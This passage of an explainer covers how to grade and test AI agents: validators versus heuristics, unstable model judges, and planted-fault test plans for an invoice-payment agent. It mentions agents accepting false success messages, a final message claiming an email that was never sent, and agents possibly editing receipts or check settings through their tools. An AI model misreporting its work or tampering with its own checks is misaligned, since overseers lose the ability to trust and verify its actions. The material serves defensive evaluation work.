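| Part | What it requires | A failure in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call | No charge call |
| Parameters | The executed arguments match the request | A charge on invoice 4471 |
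| State | The successful writes are exactly the required ones | Two charges |
| Answer | It contains every required value, and the correct tool results support all its values | "$102.00" |

The choice of grader can greatly change a model's score. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% with a text heuristic and 5.6% with the validator. The model had called no tool in 94% of these runs. The heuristic compared answers with stored texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't contain the answer. An answer passed if it contained one word from near the start of the stored text, so an invented forecast could pass by using the word "weather".

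Rankings also changed. The model o3-mini came sixth of seven with the heuristic and first with the validator, although it had only 35 graded runs.

The validator also disagreed with three human annotators, who had seen only the task descriptions, on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram compared those cases with the replayed tool results and found that the validator was right in 16 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. One person settled the disagreements using the same kind of evidence as the validator, so this isn't a fully independent test.

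### What model judges add

A model judge can assess what is hard to check with code, such as whether a message is clear or a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but its verdicts can depend heavily on the prompt. Gurram tried 17 combinations of model and prompt, and agreement with the human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Scores can also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the judge-scored benchmark LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, and the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour changed between runs, and the grading criteria also changed because a model wrote new ones each time.

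To limit these problems, Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which code first checks whether the required changes happened. A judge then assesses only the qualities that code can't test, and it can't overturn a failed code check. This method agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and in all 19 disagreements it was too strict. The team found lower agreement, 69 to 90%, for the four existing benchmarks, but those used different tasks, and the team designed the new tasks themselves.

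A judge also needs the right evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took verdicts that seven models had got right with the original record of a run and asked for them again with part of the record hidden:

| How the record changed | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several steps appear as one larger action | 31.0% |
| Another agent's steps are hidden and only its result appears | 30.9% |
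| Earlier history is cut | 20.3% |

For the invoice agent, the first change might replace the charge and the email with a single line, "process_invoice: completed". A judge couldn't tell from that line whether the customer received the receipt.

A lost verdict was either wrong or missing. When several steps appeared as one, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. These judges lost more verdicts overall, but they may be better for payments, because a person can review a case that has no verdict, while a wrong verdict may go unnoticed.

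Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test, asking the judges again with the same reduced record recovered 23 to 33%, so some losses came from unstable judges rather than missing evidence. Restoring the exact steps in that test recovered 74 to 83%. A harness should therefore give a judge the original receipts for the claim it is checking, not a summary of the run.

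### A test plan with planted faults

Before deployment, developers can plant known faults and see whether the checks respond correctly. The tests should use copies of the services or test accounts, with a separate ledger of every effect. For the invoice agent, the plan could include these cases:

| Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Software changes the amount in the call to $1,200.00 | The executor refuses the call |
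| The invoice lookup returns two of the three lines and no error | The harness marks the result as incomplete |
| The payment service reports success but makes no charge | The harness finds no charge and blocks the report |
| The charge goes through but the response gets lost | A retry with the same key creates no second charge |
| The payment service executes the request twice | The harness finds both charges and alerts a person |
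| The final message claims an email that the agent never sent | The harness blocks the claim |
| The payment records are unavailable | The verdict is "unknown", and the case goes to a person |

A check loses its value if the agent can write its inputs, so the plan should also include attempts to edit the receipts, the approval record and the check's settings through every tool the agent has.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a good procedure for planting faults in *SSCBench*. They first ran each task without a fault and used it only if the agent solved it, so that a later failure was less likely to come from the task itself. They also confirmed that each fault had taken effect. This matters because agents don't always make the call that the fault targets. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, they didn't make it in 118 of 2,100 runs. Counting such runs as successes would make a check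 look better than it is.

One fault in He and colleagues' study blocked a change to a flight reservation but still returned a success message. Agents relied on the false message in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, so it was usually not ignoring evidence when it relied on the message. It saw the reservation afterwards in another 27 runs and never saw it in 57. A test report should distinguish these groups, because an agent that never checks the reservation needs an automatic query, while one that sees it is unchanged and continues needs a hard stop.

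Tool wording can also change the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs that relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. Developers should therefore run the tests with the exact tool descriptions and messages they plan to deploy.

The tests need two kinds of control. Runs without a fault show how often the check raises a false alarm in normal use. Runs in which a fault occurred but the agent handled it correctly show whether the check can tell a faulty tool from a faulty agent. In He and colleagues' study, one model judge wrongly flagged 5 of 32 runs without a fault and 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the planted fault. A schema validator flagged no runs, so it raised no false alarms but also missed every run in which the agent relied on the fault.

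Each task should run several times with the check and several times without it. The repeated LiveMCPBench scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, and a five-point improvement could easily be chance. If the check withholds answers, the plan also needs a condition that withholds the same number of answers at random. If the check requests revisions, the plan needs a condition that requests revisions at random.

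It takes many runs to show that a check rarely raises false alarms. If it raises none in n independent runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. It takes 300 runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below about 1%, and 600 to show that it is below about 0.5%.

He et al. recommend reporting prevention, revision and repair separately. If an agent tries to charge $1,200, refusing the call prevents the harm. If the charge has already gone through, correcting the report is a revision, but only a refund repairs the damage. In 26 of 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged reservation too late, they no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. This doesn't show whether anyone had fixed the reservation.

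Planted faults measure how well the checks respond, but not how often such faults occur in real use. To estimate their frequency, developers can run the agent on a small share of real tasks and have people review a random sample of its answers, including some that passed every check. Reviewing 100 answers at 10.8 minutes each would take about 18 hours.
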